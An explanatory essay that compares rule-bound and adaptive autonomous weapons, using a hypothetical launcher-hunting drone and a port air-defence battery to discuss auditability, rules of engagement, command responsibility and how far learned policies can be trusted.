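# Deterministic and adaptive autonomy in weapons: auditability, mission performance and commanders' trust

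## What deterministic, adaptive and auditable mean

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action from an operator once a person has activated it. In a rule-bound system, people write explicit conditions for each decision, and a reader can go through them one by one. An adaptive system learns its behaviour from data or from trial and error, usually in simulation, and what it has learned is stored in a large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Officers, lawyers and engineers disagree over which kind a commander should use in combat. Much of that disagreement is about auditability, the degree to which a reviewer can establish what a system will do, or why it did what it did, and compare that with its orders.

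The choice is becoming a practical one. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg reporters who saw it and whose story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon replied that a human stays in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

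### A drone that loses its link

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to find a mobile air-defence launcher that could shoot down helicopters due to cross the area at dawn. The commander authorises a strike on any launcher of that type inside a box ten kilometres square, until 06:00. At 05:20 enemy jamming cuts the radio link, and after that nobody can approve a strike, correct the drone or call it back.

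A rule-bound drone might carry conditions like these:

- IF the link has been down for 60 seconds, THEN climb and try to reconnect for five minutes.
- IF there is still no link, THEN resume the search until 06:00.
- IF a vehicle matches the launcher with a score of at least 0.90, AND it is inside the box, AND it is before 06:00, AND the sensors detect no civilian within 150 metres, THEN strike.
- IF it is 06:00, THEN fly home.

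At 05:41 the camera picks up a vehicle under netting beside a barn, and the recognition software returns a score of 0.84, which does not meet the strike condition. The drone keeps searching, finds nothing better and flies home. The vehicle is a launcher, and it is still there when the helicopters are due. A reviewer can identify the exact condition that stopped the strike.

The adaptive drone has no such line. Its designers ran it through a great many simulated searches and rewarded the runs that ended well. The result is a function that takes in camera images, position, fuel and time, and outputs the next manoeuvre or a weapon release. Over the same barn, it might drop lower and circle for a view under the netting, because such detours led to rewards in training, and then strike the launcher. It might also go through the same steps and strike a grain truck with a ladder on its roof. Either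 way, the reviewer has a record of numbers and has to work out what they meant.

Weapons that search for vehicles on their own are an old idea. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes a US Army missile designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles, each able to search for enemy armoured vehicles and attack them.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual starting point is the January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", wording that *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses as its model of the standard view. Sari (2026) points out that the directive's glossary defines an "operator" as a person. The definition still includes a weapon that an operator can watch and override, as long as the weapon could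 proceed without them.

The directive separately defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets an operator has selected. The old submunitions probably belong in this class, since people chose the concentration of vehicles and the munition only selected a vehicle within it. The drone in the example does not belong there, because its commander named a type of vehicle and an area without knowing whether any particular launcher was there.

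The American wording may change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg story. Lundgren and Wood still quoted the 2023 text in November.

States have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, though they are closer than they were. They have discussed the weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States wrote that the lack of consensus in the treaty's expert group about which weapons were at issue had caused states' views of the outcome to diverge. The group then adopted a report by consensus on 4 September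 2026, as its chair recounted in a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That report characterises *lethal* autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

The paragraph does not settle the definition. In the session before adoption, according to a machine transcript from the United Nations, the chair called it a "working characterization", and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that it was descriptive and that the text created no new legal obligations. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the Review Conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

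Under the chair's explanation, however, a system's capabilities determine whether it fits the characterisation, whatever its designers built it for. A system still fits if people define only a category of targets and the system determines what to attack within that category. On that reading, both versions of the drone qualify, the one with four written conditions and the one with a trained network.

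Lundgren and Wood stress that the standard view of autonomous weapons covers purely mechanical devices as well as the most sophisticated AI, and opaque systems as well as transparent ones. Even landmines fall under it. A weapon can therefore count as autonomous whether or not anyone can audit it.

### Rules of engagement and commander's intent

An audit compares behaviour with orders, which take two forms: rules of engagement and commander's intent. Trying to turn each into software produces very different results. Rules of engagement are directives on when, against whom and how a force may use weapons. Commander's intent is a statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits.

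Rules of engagement are already written roughly as conditions, and a good part of a typical set concerns places, times and categories, which software can test. "Strike only launchers of this type, inside the box, before 06:00, with no civilians close by" needs little rearranging to become code. Someone still has to choose the numbers, such as the 150 metres used for "close by" and the score of 0.90 used for "of this type". Other rules are harder to code. Applying a rule that permits force against a person who shows hostile intent requires interpreting behaviour, and applying the legal ban on disproportionate civilian harm requires weighing that harm against the expected military advantage.

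The intent behind the same mission is to get the helicopters across safely at dawn. Commanders state their intent because written conditions can only cover the cases their author foresaw. For example, the drone may find that the crew has abandoned the launcher, or it may find a newer model that the rules do not list but that is just as dangerous to the helicopters. The crew may also hear the drone, switch off the radar and hide in the trees until seven, which would serve the commander's purpose without a shot being fired.

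Intent also depends on facts that the drone's sensors cannot supply. If headquarters cancels the flight at 05:30, the drone cannot learn of it, and a strike at 05:41 satisfies every rule but serves no purpose. Intent is also harder to encode because a condition is either met or not, while a purpose can be served to different degrees and competes with other purposes. An officer can use judgement to decide how much risk to the farm is acceptable for a better chance for the helicopters, but a programmer has to set that amount in advance as a number.

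Writing the purpose as a score for the software to maximise, with points for a safe crossing and deductions for civilian harm and for losing the drone, still leaves the difficulty of choosing the weights and measuring "safe". Adaptive systems have the same problem, because people also write the reward used in training. If the designers reward destroying launchers, the system learns to hunt them and will keep doing so even when a launcher that stays hidden and silent would serve the purpose. The gap between intent and conditions is therefore a disadvantage of rule-bound systems only to the extent that training captures the purpose better than a list of conditions does, which has to be shown case by case.

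According to Lundgren and Wood, Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2017 called a system autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The ministry added that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop them. Lundgren and Wood object that hardly any system met so strict a definition, which let the ministry disown such weapons. The ministry has since softened the definition.

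### Repeatable, inspectable, fixed

In argument, "deterministic" often slides into "understandable", and "adaptive" into "changing in the field". Neither follows. It helps to write a system's choice as

a = f(x, s; θ)

where x is the sensor input, s is the internal state (timers, the map so far, vehicles already seen), θ stands for the rules or learned parameters, and a is the action.

A system is *repeatable* if the same x and s, with the same θ, always give the same a. "Deterministic" means only this. A system is *inspectable* if a person can find the reason for a by reading f and θ. It is *fixed* if θ is still the one the authorities approved. Common designs combine these properties differently.

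| System | Repeatable | Inspectable | Fixed since approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-THEN rule set | Yes, unless a rule includes a random choice | Yes, condition by condition; harder when many rules interact | Yes, until someone edits it |
| Frozen neural network | Yes, if the software and hardware compute it the same way each time | No; the parameters are open to view but do not read as reasons | Yes |
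| Continually learning network | Only between updates, or with a saved copy of the parameters | No | No |
| Language model that samples its outputs | No, unless engineers store and reuse the random seed and all other settings | Partly in appearance; it can output a rationale, which may differ from what produced the action | Yes if frozen, though its instructions and context may change |

Readers most often misread the row on the frozen network. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and with its parameters frozen it can be fully deterministic, returning 0.84 every time it is given the stored picture of the netted vehicle. It is still opaque. An engineer can print out every parameter, but none of them stands for "netting" or "launch rail", and the engineer cannot tell from the printout why the score was 0.84 when 0.91 would have released a weapon.

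Repeatability is also weaker than predictability. Outside a laboratory, a system hardly ever receives exactly the same input twice. A second later the light has shifted, the drone has moved and thousands of pixels have changed, so even a deterministic network may return a different answer. Rule sets also have sharp thresholds, where 0.89 and 0.90 lead to opposite actions, but a reader can see where those thresholds are.

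The language model, by contrast, draws each next word at random from a weighted list, so the same command can produce different plans on different runs. Designers can turn off the random draw or store the seed that drives it. Even then, parallel processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the resulting rounding differences can occasionally change the result.

A weapon can also be inspectable and fixed without being repeatable. One example is a drone whose written rules include picking its next search leg at random, so that the enemy cannot anticipate it. A simple pressure mine has all three properties and is about as auditable as a weapon can be, but an audit would show that it will go off under a child. Auditability lets a reviewer find out whether a weapon will stay within its orders, but does not ensure that it will.

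A legal argument depends on the difference between s and θ. Lundgren and Wood criticise an earlier definition, by Taddeo and Blanchard, on which an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states and may also change its own transition rules. They argue that deploying any such weapon would be illegal, because nobody could assure in advance that its use would be lawful. The argument is strong against learning in the field, since a review of last month's parameters is little guide to this month's, and Directive 3000.09 calls for fresh testing when learning changes a system. But the argument is too broad when applied to internal states, because it would also rule out the rule-bound drone, which changes its 60-second timer without human approval. Review should therefore focus on whether θ changes.

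### Auditing before, during and after

In an audit before use, auditors check what the system will do. They need orders precise enough to compare with its behaviour, the exact version of the software that will fly, and either logic that a person can read or tests that cover the conditions of use. For the rule-bound drone, a lawyer and a programmer could read the four conditions and argue about the 150 metres. For the adaptive one, they would have to test it on many barns, trucks and launchers and count the results. In both cases, the findings apply on the battlefield only if the system does not change after the audit.

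During use, the auditor is a person watching the system. They need a live display they can understand, showing what the system has detected and what it is about to do, and enough time to stop it. The commander in the example has none of this after 05:20. Any supervision after that point has to be on board, which is one reason some designers add a rule checker, a fixed software layer that permits or blocks each action a learned system proposes.

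The audit after an event depends above all on records: the sensor inputs, the internal state, the software version or parameters at that moment, any random seed, and the orders then in force. Because a frozen network is repeatable, investigators with a full log can replay its computation exactly. They can also remove the netting from the stored picture and see whether the score changes, which gives evidence about causes even if it never provides a readable reason. For a continually learning network, they need a saved copy of the parameters as they stood at 05:41, because the network has changed since then. A rule set is the quickest to audit, provided the log survives. A drone that destroys itself on its target also destroys its recorder, and with the link down it cannot have sent the data home first, so investigators may have to guess the inputs even when the rules are clear.

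Diplomats have their own terms for much of this. The experts' draft report of July 2026 required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep the paragraph containing these requirements in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots has also argued that an adequate understanding of a system's effects depends on those four qualities. Predictability and reliability mostly concern the audit before use, traceability concerns the audit afterwards, and explainability is close to what "inspectable" means above. The draft indicates what many states were prepared to discuss, but it is weaker evidence of what all of them accepted, since Austria said after the adoption that important paragraphs were no longer in the text.

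### Where the positions part

Supporters of rule-bound weapons argue that a commander can answer for force only if someone could read and check the conditions for using it before launch. Supporters of adaptive weapons reply that enemies create situations the rule-writers did not imagine, so a system trained on a wide range of situations will complete more missions and may strike fewer wrong targets. A third group would have a learned system propose actions and a fixed rule checker approve or reject them.

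They disagree partly about values, but much of the dispute is about facts. The rule-bound drone looked easy to audit, yet its decisive number, the 0.84, came from recognition software that is very likely a neural network, so it is unclear how much the readable rules reveal. Weighing the lost launcher against the spared grain truck requires knowing how often each occurs, which means measuring both the share of missions that succeed and the share of engagements that break the rules. It is also unclear how far testing and legal review can substitute for reading the logic. And commanders may rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with any of this, such as having seen it work.

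## The case for rule-bound weapons

Armed forces have used rule-bound weapons for decades, mostly against aircraft and missiles, whose attacks can be over before a person works out what is happening. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) reported that at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could engage targets on their own under human supervision. People who favour written rules for newer weapons, such as a drone that hunts for launchers, begin their case with this experience.

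### Conditions set by the crew

Three American systems are cited most often: Aegis, which defends warships; Patriot, the Army's ground-based air and missile defence system; and Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar. Only the general outline of their logic is public.

In a 1987 manual, the U.S. Army called Patriot its first fully automated, software-driven air-defence weapon. Crews could set engagement to automatic or semiautomatic and, separately, target identification to automatic or manual. John Hawley, an Army psychologist writing for CNAS (2017), called semiautomatic Patriot "still very much an operator-in-the-loop system" and described the automatic mode as a significant jump. A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s.

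On Navy ships, the crew's settings are called "doctrine". The U.S. Navy's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for combat-system manuals, describes how crews enter doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions to threats. In effect, officers decide in calm conditions which kinds of track (the system's running record of one object in the air) should trigger which response. Phalanx has a narrower job. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01.44*, a 2022 manual, describes a trailer-mounted version that detects incoming rockets, shells and mortar rounds and destroys them in the air, and can also give warning without firing.

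Written rules work well with radar tracks because the tracks consist largely of numbers, such as range, height, speed and heading, plus a yes or no on whether the aircraft answered an electronic challenge with a friendly code. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020) gives examples of criteria for declaring an aircraft hostile: it begins to attack, it appears to be in an attack posture, or it fails to provide a friendly code. A computer can check directly for the friendly code, but someone first has to define "attack posture" in speeds and headings, just as someone had to choose 150 metres for "close by" in the drone's rules.

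In an April 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, contrasted the Aegis and Patriot systems with machine learning. It quoted a description of their software as "straightforward, deterministic IF-THEN codes" of a kind that dates from the punch-card era. The systems have had fatal accidents, but ARI said engineers could afterwards trace the logic that led to them.

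Former deputy defence secretary Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, describes two limits that designers placed on earlier American autonomous weapons. The weapon compared what it detected with a library of approved targets and attacked only what matched. Designers also restricted the area and duration of its search.

Those limits worked best where there was little else to hit. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine fielded in 1979, listened only for submarines and ignored surface ships, and no civilian objects operated at that depth. LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon designed to hunt missile launchers on land, also had a target library and could search an area of 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially with a larger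 search area or a longer search. LOCAAS is much more like the drone in the example than Aegis is, so the good record of rule-bound weapons at sea and in the air is probably due partly to their surroundings as well as their rules.

### Hold, tight and free

The air situation changes faster than anyone can rewrite software. American commanders therefore have three weapons control statuses, which widen or narrow permission to fire without changing the rest of the rules. *FM 3-01* takes its definitions from joint doctrine:

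- **Weapons hold** is the most restrictive. Units may fire only in self-defence or when proper higher authority orders it.
- **Weapons tight** is the normal status. Units may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement.
- **Weapons free** is the least restrictive. Units may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly.

The move from tight to free changes what happens to aircraft that nobody has managed to identify:

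| Identity of the track | Hold | Tight | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | No | No | No |
| Unknown | No | No | Yes |
| Hostile | Only in self-defence or on order | Yes | Yes |

An area air defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, declares a status for an area and time. The status can apply to one weapon system, one volume of airspace or one type of aircraft, so a commander who is worried about missiles but expects friendly helicopters can set a different status for each.

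Fire control orders apply to a single target. "Hold fire" is the emergency order to stop shooting and, if technically possible, to keep missiles already in flight from intercepting. "Engage hold" applies only to Patriot and THAAD, another missile-defence system. It prevents automatic engagement of a specified target but does not stop missiles already in flight.

Doctrine also covers the problem the drone had at 05:20. When a unit loses all contact with higher headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility for firing but must still follow the existing rules of engagement, the control status and any earlier directives. The Army calls this "autonomous operations", though the term refers to a crew on its own rather than a machine.

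The Army wrote the statuses for people, and Patriot crews typically still need an order from a higher engagement authority before firing at aircraft. But each status requires only a test on one label, so it is easy to put into software. Changing the status changes the rules in force, which corresponds to changing θ in the formula for a system's choice. Unlike when a system learns in the field, the commander picks one of three settings that reviewers have already examined, and it is clear who made the change and when.

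### One audit, from launch to correction

Suppose a battery of short-range missiles is defending a port. Its crew has switched on automatic fire against drones, and the software launches only if all six conditions below are true. The example is invented, but the conditions follow the categories in *FM 3-01* and *JP 3-01*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2017 manual on countering air and missile threats.

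| | Condition in the software | Clause of the rules of engagement | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The track is inside the battery's 20 km zone | Units engage only within their assigned zone | Area air defence commander |
| 2 | The track is outside every safe corridor | Units do not engage aircraft in published corridors | Airspace control authority |
| 3 | The track has returned no valid friendly code | Units do not engage aircraft identified as friendly | Joint force commander, who approves the identification criteria |
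| 4 | The status is free, OR it is tight and the track has crossed the harbour line | Units fire as the control status permits; a drone surveying the port is hostile | Regional air defence commander orders the status; the battery's fire control officer enters it |
| 5 | No order to hold or cease fire covers the track | Units obey fire control orders | Regional air defence commander |
| 6 | Automatic fire against drones is on | The battery commander may authorise automatic fire at drones | Battery commander |

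At 03:17 the battery shoots down a drone that turns out to be a friendly reconnaissance aircraft with a dead transponder. The log entry reads: rule version 12; track 4127; 14 km north of the port; outside all corridors; no friendly code; harbour line not crossed; status free; no hold order; automatic fire on; launch.

A reviewer could proceed like this:

1. Check that version 12 is the version the authorities approved, then run the logged values through it again. The result is "launch", so the rules account for the shot and there is no need to suspect a malfunction in them.
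2. Go through the six conditions. All of them were true, and each was necessary, so this step alone does not show where the mistake was.
3. Compare each logged value with the orders in force at 03:17. Five agree. The fourth does not: the regional commander had ordered weapons free from 02:20 to 03:00 and weapons tight after that, but the battery's software still had the status as free.
4. Change that value to tight and run the event again. The drone had not crossed the harbour line, so the fourth condition fails and there is no launch. The out-of-date status permitted the engagement.
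5. Look up who set it. The fire control officer entered "free" at 02:21, on a valid order. The battery acknowledged the order to return to tight at 02:58, but nobody entered it.

The reviewer now knows whom to question and about what. If the second order had never arrived, the same steps would have led the reviewer to headquarters instead. This doesn't settle who is to blame, since the officer may have been dealing with three other tracks at 03:00. It also doesn't clear the battery commander, because *FM 3-01* makes commanders accountable for their subordinates' decisions as well as their own.

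As a correction, an engineer proposes giving every status entry an end time, after which the software treats the status as tight. The rule set is small enough to check completely. Five conditions have a yes-or-no answer, and the fourth condition depends on three statuses and on whether the track has crossed the line, which makes 2⁵ × 3 × 2 = 192 combinations. In version 12, three of them lead to a launch. Adding "expired or not" doubles the total to 384, of which six lead to a launch.

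One of the six is a mistake. If a commander orders weapons "hold" and the entry expires, the software falls back to "tight" and may fire at a hostile drone that the commander had told it to leave alone. So the engineer changes the correction to cover only an expired "free", and the list drops to five. When the engineer reruns the logged event, the new version does not launch.

This case is the best practical argument for written rules. People found a fault in the rules, corrected it, found a second fault in the correction, and could show that the final list contained no other unwanted combination. Retraining a network on the same accident might also prevent a repeat, but nobody could list everything else the retraining had changed.

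The check covers combinations of answers but cannot establish that the answers themselves are right. The entry "No friendly code" was true, but the aircraft was friendly. The example is also very small, and each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the length of the list.

### Foresight and command responsibility

The moral argument begins with a U.S. Army principle of command: "Though commanders may delegate authority, they cannot delegate responsibility." Work, who wants more AI in weapons, agrees that people cannot transfer responsibility for using force to a machine. He adds that anyone who authorises such a weapon needs enough information about its expected performance, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.

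Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, sets out the usual philosophical conditions for moral responsibility: a person must be free to decide, know the circumstances, be capable of acting, and be able to reasonably foresee the consequences. Someone who could not have foreseen an outcome is therefore not morally responsible for it. Devitt worries about the officer who is formally in charge but has lost track of what a complex system is doing, and who then takes the blame for it. She calls such a person a "cooked" apple, as distinct from the bad apples who knew what they were doing.

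Together, these claims make a serious case. The commander will have to answer for whatever the weapon does, but demanding that answer is fair and useful only if the commander could have foreseen that kind of behaviour. Written conditions make this foresight possible. The commander at the port could have read the fourth line and understood that "weapons free" would expose any friendly drone with a broken transponder. With a learned system, the commander might know that it misidentifies two vehicles in a hundred, but not which two or why.

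Writing from the US National Defense University, though in their own names, Annett and Giordano (2025) argue in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that "technical performance without auditability reduces command authority to observation". On this view, if a weapon usually succeeds but nobody can examine why, its commander can watch the results but has no basis for directing the next mission differently.

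The proposed remedy is a framework called synthesized command. Developers encode the system's basic logic, operational commanders set the mission's parameters and ethical limits, and supervisors in the field stay in contact and can override the system. A continuous archive records the system's actions, the sequence of its decisions and its operators' inputs, so that investigators can review any action afterwards.

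Annett and Giordano ask for transparent decision paths, and for immediate human evaluation and approval before a system designates or engages a target, but they do not ask for rule-bound weapons by name. They accept that human approval takes time and think the delay may improve judgement. The approval requirement would prevent either drone from striking after losing its link, no matter how readable its rules were. Supporters of rule-bound autonomy can use the premise about auditability, but they need a separate argument for letting the weapon fire without human approval.

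The step about foresight is the most open to challenge, because commanders have long answered for weapons whose individual effects they could not predict. Half the American bombs dropped over Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from the aiming point, according to Work. An officer who ordered such a raid could foresee the spread but not where any one bomb would land. If foreseeing the spread was enough to make the officer answerable for the raid, a measured error rate might be enough for a learned weapon.

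Supporters can answer that the two kinds of error behave differently. Engineers know what makes bombs scatter and can estimate how wind or altitude will change the pattern. A recognition network's error rate holds for conditions like those in its tests, and ARI stresses that performance can fall quickly and without warning in other conditions. This is a good reason to distrust an error rate measured in one place and used in another, but a weaker reason to distrust one measured in the conditions where the weapon will fight, if anyone can reproduce them. The argument from responsibility therefore favours rule-bound weapons most clearly in unfamiliar places, but the people writing the rules are also most likely to have left something out for those places.

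### Control directives written in advance

Foresight also takes time, which a commander doesn't have once a missile is seconds away or the radio link is gone. Devitt proposes that commanders do this thinking earlier, by signing an *advance control directive* for the period when nobody can intervene. She borrows the idea from medicine, where patients can sign an advance care directive saying which treatments to give or withhold once they can no longer decide.

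Preparing the document matters more than signing it. The commander would work through simulated scenarios with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and experienced operators. They would slow the simulation for a system that acts in milliseconds, so that people could follow each decision, and speed it up for one that spends weeks crossing an ocean. The commander would learn how the system behaves, decide what to permit, and record the result. Devitt thinks of the document as an explicit contract that investigators can later compare with what happened.

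For the drone in the example, the directive would describe its sensors and their weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, and the mission it may carry out. It would record the legal limits, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and which functions the manufacturer or the commander is responsible for. It would also contain safety procedures, a plan for a crashed drone, and the records the drone must keep. Much of the value would come from planners having to consider awkward questions early, such as what the drone should do about an abandoned launcher, or what it should do if the flight it is protecting may have been cancelled. Devitt points out that planners also have to decide what the system should leave alone, since commanders are responsible for omissions too.

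Rule-bound weapons suit Devitt's proposal for directives well. She expects that a system, unlike a patient, will be unable to change its mind or depart from the actions its directive authorises. Reviewers can check this in a rule-bound system by comparing the directive with the code. In a learned system they can only test for it, and Devitt concedes that a contract may not fully explain emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody specifically designed. She does not limit directives to rule-bound systems, though. She argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, it should have a directive that sets out the justification.

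Devitt also acknowledges that advance care directives, the medical precedent, have helped some patients, but that there is plenty of evidence that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways the patient did not imagine when signing. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. A directive can prove that a commander thought carefully about the foreseeable cases, which has some value in an inquiry, but it does not help in a case that nobody raised.

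### An enemy who learns the rules

Fixed rules also have a practical weakness, because an enemy who works them out can plan around them. At the port, the rules of engagement treat a drone that is surveying the harbour as hostile, but the software only tests whether it has crossed a line. Under weapons tight, an enemy drone can stay a hundred metres outside the line and photograph ships all night. The enemy can discover this without stealing the code, by sending cheap drones along different routes and noting which ones come back.

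In its doctrine manual *FM 3-01.44*, the U.S. Army warns that adversaries have watched its capabilities closely and look for vulnerabilities to exploit. They may use jamming that gives radar operators a false location, speed or altitude, or send a mix of aircraft and missiles from several directions at once to overwhelm a defence.

Supporters of rule-bound weapons reasonably reply that commanders can keep the thresholds secret and vary them, and that the control statuses exist so that commanders can change the rules during a battle. When an enemy does find a gap, the log records the condition that let the drone escape, so engineers can rewrite that condition and test the combinations again.

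Opponents can exploit learned systems as well. According to ARI, they can corrupt training data or design inputs to mislead a model. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies a truck with 95 per cent confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs of wheels. Engineers may find it much harder to work out what fooled a network than what fooled a rule-bound system, and harder still to know whether they have fixed the problem.

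Pentagon policy favours neither deterministic nor adaptive weapons. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 calls for testing that provides sufficient confidence that weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Paul Scharre pointed out in notes published by CNAS (2023) that the previous version had used the stricter word "ensure".

The reply is more convincing about finding a gap than about closing it in time. The drone outside the harbour line can keep taking photographs until someone notices it, and a weapon that has lost its link cannot receive a new rule at all. The commander could close the gap by moving the line five kilometres out or ordering weapons free, but either change would make the battery more likely to shoot down another friendly drone with a dead transponder. Written rules do not reduce that risk, though they let the commander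 see it before making the change.

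## The case for adaptive weapons

Supporters of adaptive weapons expect enemies to keep finding situations that the rule-writers did not foresee, as they did at the harbour line. They would instead train a system on far more situations than anyone could write rules for, and judge it by its results.

### How a policy is learned

In machine learning, a *policy* is the function that turns what a system senses into what it does next, the f in a = f(x, s; θ). Programmers write the parameters θ of a rule-bound weapon by hand, as conditions, while engineers of an adaptive weapon set up a process that searches for a good θ.

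Engineers start with a simulator, a program that generates terrain, weather, vehicles and a hiding enemy, and calculates what the drone's sensors would detect. They also write a reward, a formula that scores each simulated mission. At first the parameters are mostly random and the drone flies badly. After each batch of missions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make choices that led to high scores more likely. It also occasionally makes the drone try something unusual, because a policy that only repeated what already worked would never improve. After a great many missions, the average score stops rising. The engineers then freeze the parameters, θ, test the result and load copies onto the drones.

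The numbers in the reward amount to instructions. Suppose a strike on a launcher earns 10 points, a strike on a civilian vehicle costs 100, and flying home without striking scores zero. If the vehicle is a launcher with probability p, a strike earns on average

10p − 100(1 − p)

points, which is more than zero only when p is above about 0.91. With no chance of a better look, a well-trained policy would behave roughly as if someone had written that threshold into it, and it is close to the 0.90 in the rule-bound drone's strike condition. The two drones differ more below the threshold, where the trained one may drop lower because in the simulator a second look often settled the matter and was worth the fuel.

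Freezing the parameters θ stops the system from learning. Under continual learning, the software keeps adjusting θ with data from real missions, so the system can learn about things missing from the simulator, such as a new kind of decoy. The version in use then differs from the one the authorities approved, which complicates legal review.

Many officers who call for adaptive weapons mean systems that people modify between engagements. West, Keene and colleagues describe such systems in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article for the Australian Army's research centre. Technicians would collect data from the day's missions, retrain the model and load a new frozen version. The article calls adaptation during contact with the enemy unrealistic with current technology.

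West and colleagues also distinguish adaptability from flexibility, which means choosing from a fixed set of options, as a commander does with weapons hold, tight and free. By that standard, a frozen policy is not adaptable either, because however varied its behaviour, it does not change until people retrain it.

### Situations that nobody foresaw

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, discusses a United Nations research report's example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The people who send it in cannot know exactly what it will do because they cannot know what it will find. Wood points out that this is equally true of a soldier, or of a computer that follows fixed rules. He thinks people should ask whether they can predict what the system will do *given* a particular input.

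Both drones in the launcher example will therefore meet situations that nobody planned for. The rule-bound one does whatever its rules dictate, which is usually to fly home if its designers were careful. The adaptive one does something close to what scored well in situations that looked similar. It may act sensibly in a case that nobody listed if the resemblance is real, but it may strike a grain truck if the resemblance is only superficial. Flying home avoids that risk to the farmer but leaves the helicopters in danger.

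Learned systems also fail when they encounter something new. West and colleagues describe an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file. The training data contained nothing like this, so the system did not recognise them as people. The exercise is good evidence for West and colleagues' argument for rapid retraining, but poor evidence that a trained system copes with surprises better than one with hand-written rules. They also warn that data from military operations may be sparse, degraded or deliberately misleading, which makes a model's performance "fragile and transient".

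The argument from the number of rules is stronger, at least for some missions. Twenty more yes-or-no conditions would raise the port battery's 192 combinations of answers to about 200 million. A single rule such as "never fire outside the zone" covers many combinations, so programmers would not need a separate rule for each. Exceptions are harder to handle. A rule against striking near farm buildings needs an exception for a barn that the enemy has taken over, and that exception needs another for a farmer who has come back for his tools. Conditions about what people are doing often need such layers of exceptions, while conditions about distance, time and speed seldom do, so the argument is much better for a drone hunting over farmland than for a gun defending a ship.

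### Jamming and a changing enemy

After the link failed at 05:20, no officer could look at the vehicle under the netting and ask for another pass. Losing the link is a good reason to want autonomy, but the rule-bound drone also kept working without it. Jamming is a reason to prefer a learned system only where the officer would have contributed something that nobody could have written as rules.

People can adapt a machine to jamming without the machine itself learning. West and colleagues describe a NATO exercise in which jamming disabled the radio control of a unit's robotic vehicles. Technicians worked overnight to fit an optical link and modules that used other frequencies.

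Supporters also argue that the enemy changes tactics faster than people can rewrite rules. West and colleagues want updates within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation, for written rules as well as learned models. Their precedent is electronic warfare aircraft, whose crews already receive new libraries of enemy radar signatures in or near the theatre of war. Updating a library of signatures is closer to editing a rule than to training a policy, so the speed of updates alone does not distinguish adaptive weapons from deterministic ones.

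Machine learning has an advantage over written rules when people can recognise something but cannot describe it. It is hard to write a rule that distinguishes a new camouflage pattern from a hedge, but analysts can label new photographs and retrain a network on them, as volunteers reportedly did for Ukrainian drone units in 2022. If the enemy instead starts flying outside a limit set in the weapon's rules, changing the limit is quicker than retraining, and reviewers can check the change completely.

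Fast retraining has its own dangers. West and colleagues warn that if units arrange changes with outside technicians, nobody may check the work, and supposedly identical systems may end up with different software. They want engineering instructions like those that already control changes to army vehicles. They also want commanders to be able to reset a system's priorities between missions, for example by telling a route-clearing robot to favour speed over stealth. That would let a commander pass on a little of the intent behind an order, though someone would still have to decide how much stealth to give up for speed.

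### Fewer wrong targets

The moral argument for adaptive weapons is that they could hit fewer people by mistake. Suppose two drones each make 1,000 strikes against launchers in the same conditions. The rule-bound drone hits 40 vehicles that were not launchers and the adaptive drone hits 25. A commander who chooses the rule-bound drone because its reasons are readable accepts 15 more wrong strikes, and a clear report afterwards does little to help the people who were in those vehicles.

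This argument is hard to answer if the figures are right and the commander has no better option. But the figures have to come from conditions like those of the mission, and the error rate alone is not enough, because an adaptive drone that finds more targets will probably also strike more often. If it makes 2,000 strikes and 2.5 per cent are wrong, it hits 50 wrong vehicles. A rule-bound drone that makes 1,000 strikes with a 4 per cent error rate hits 40. Whether hitting the extra launchers justifies the ten extra mistakes is a question of proportion.

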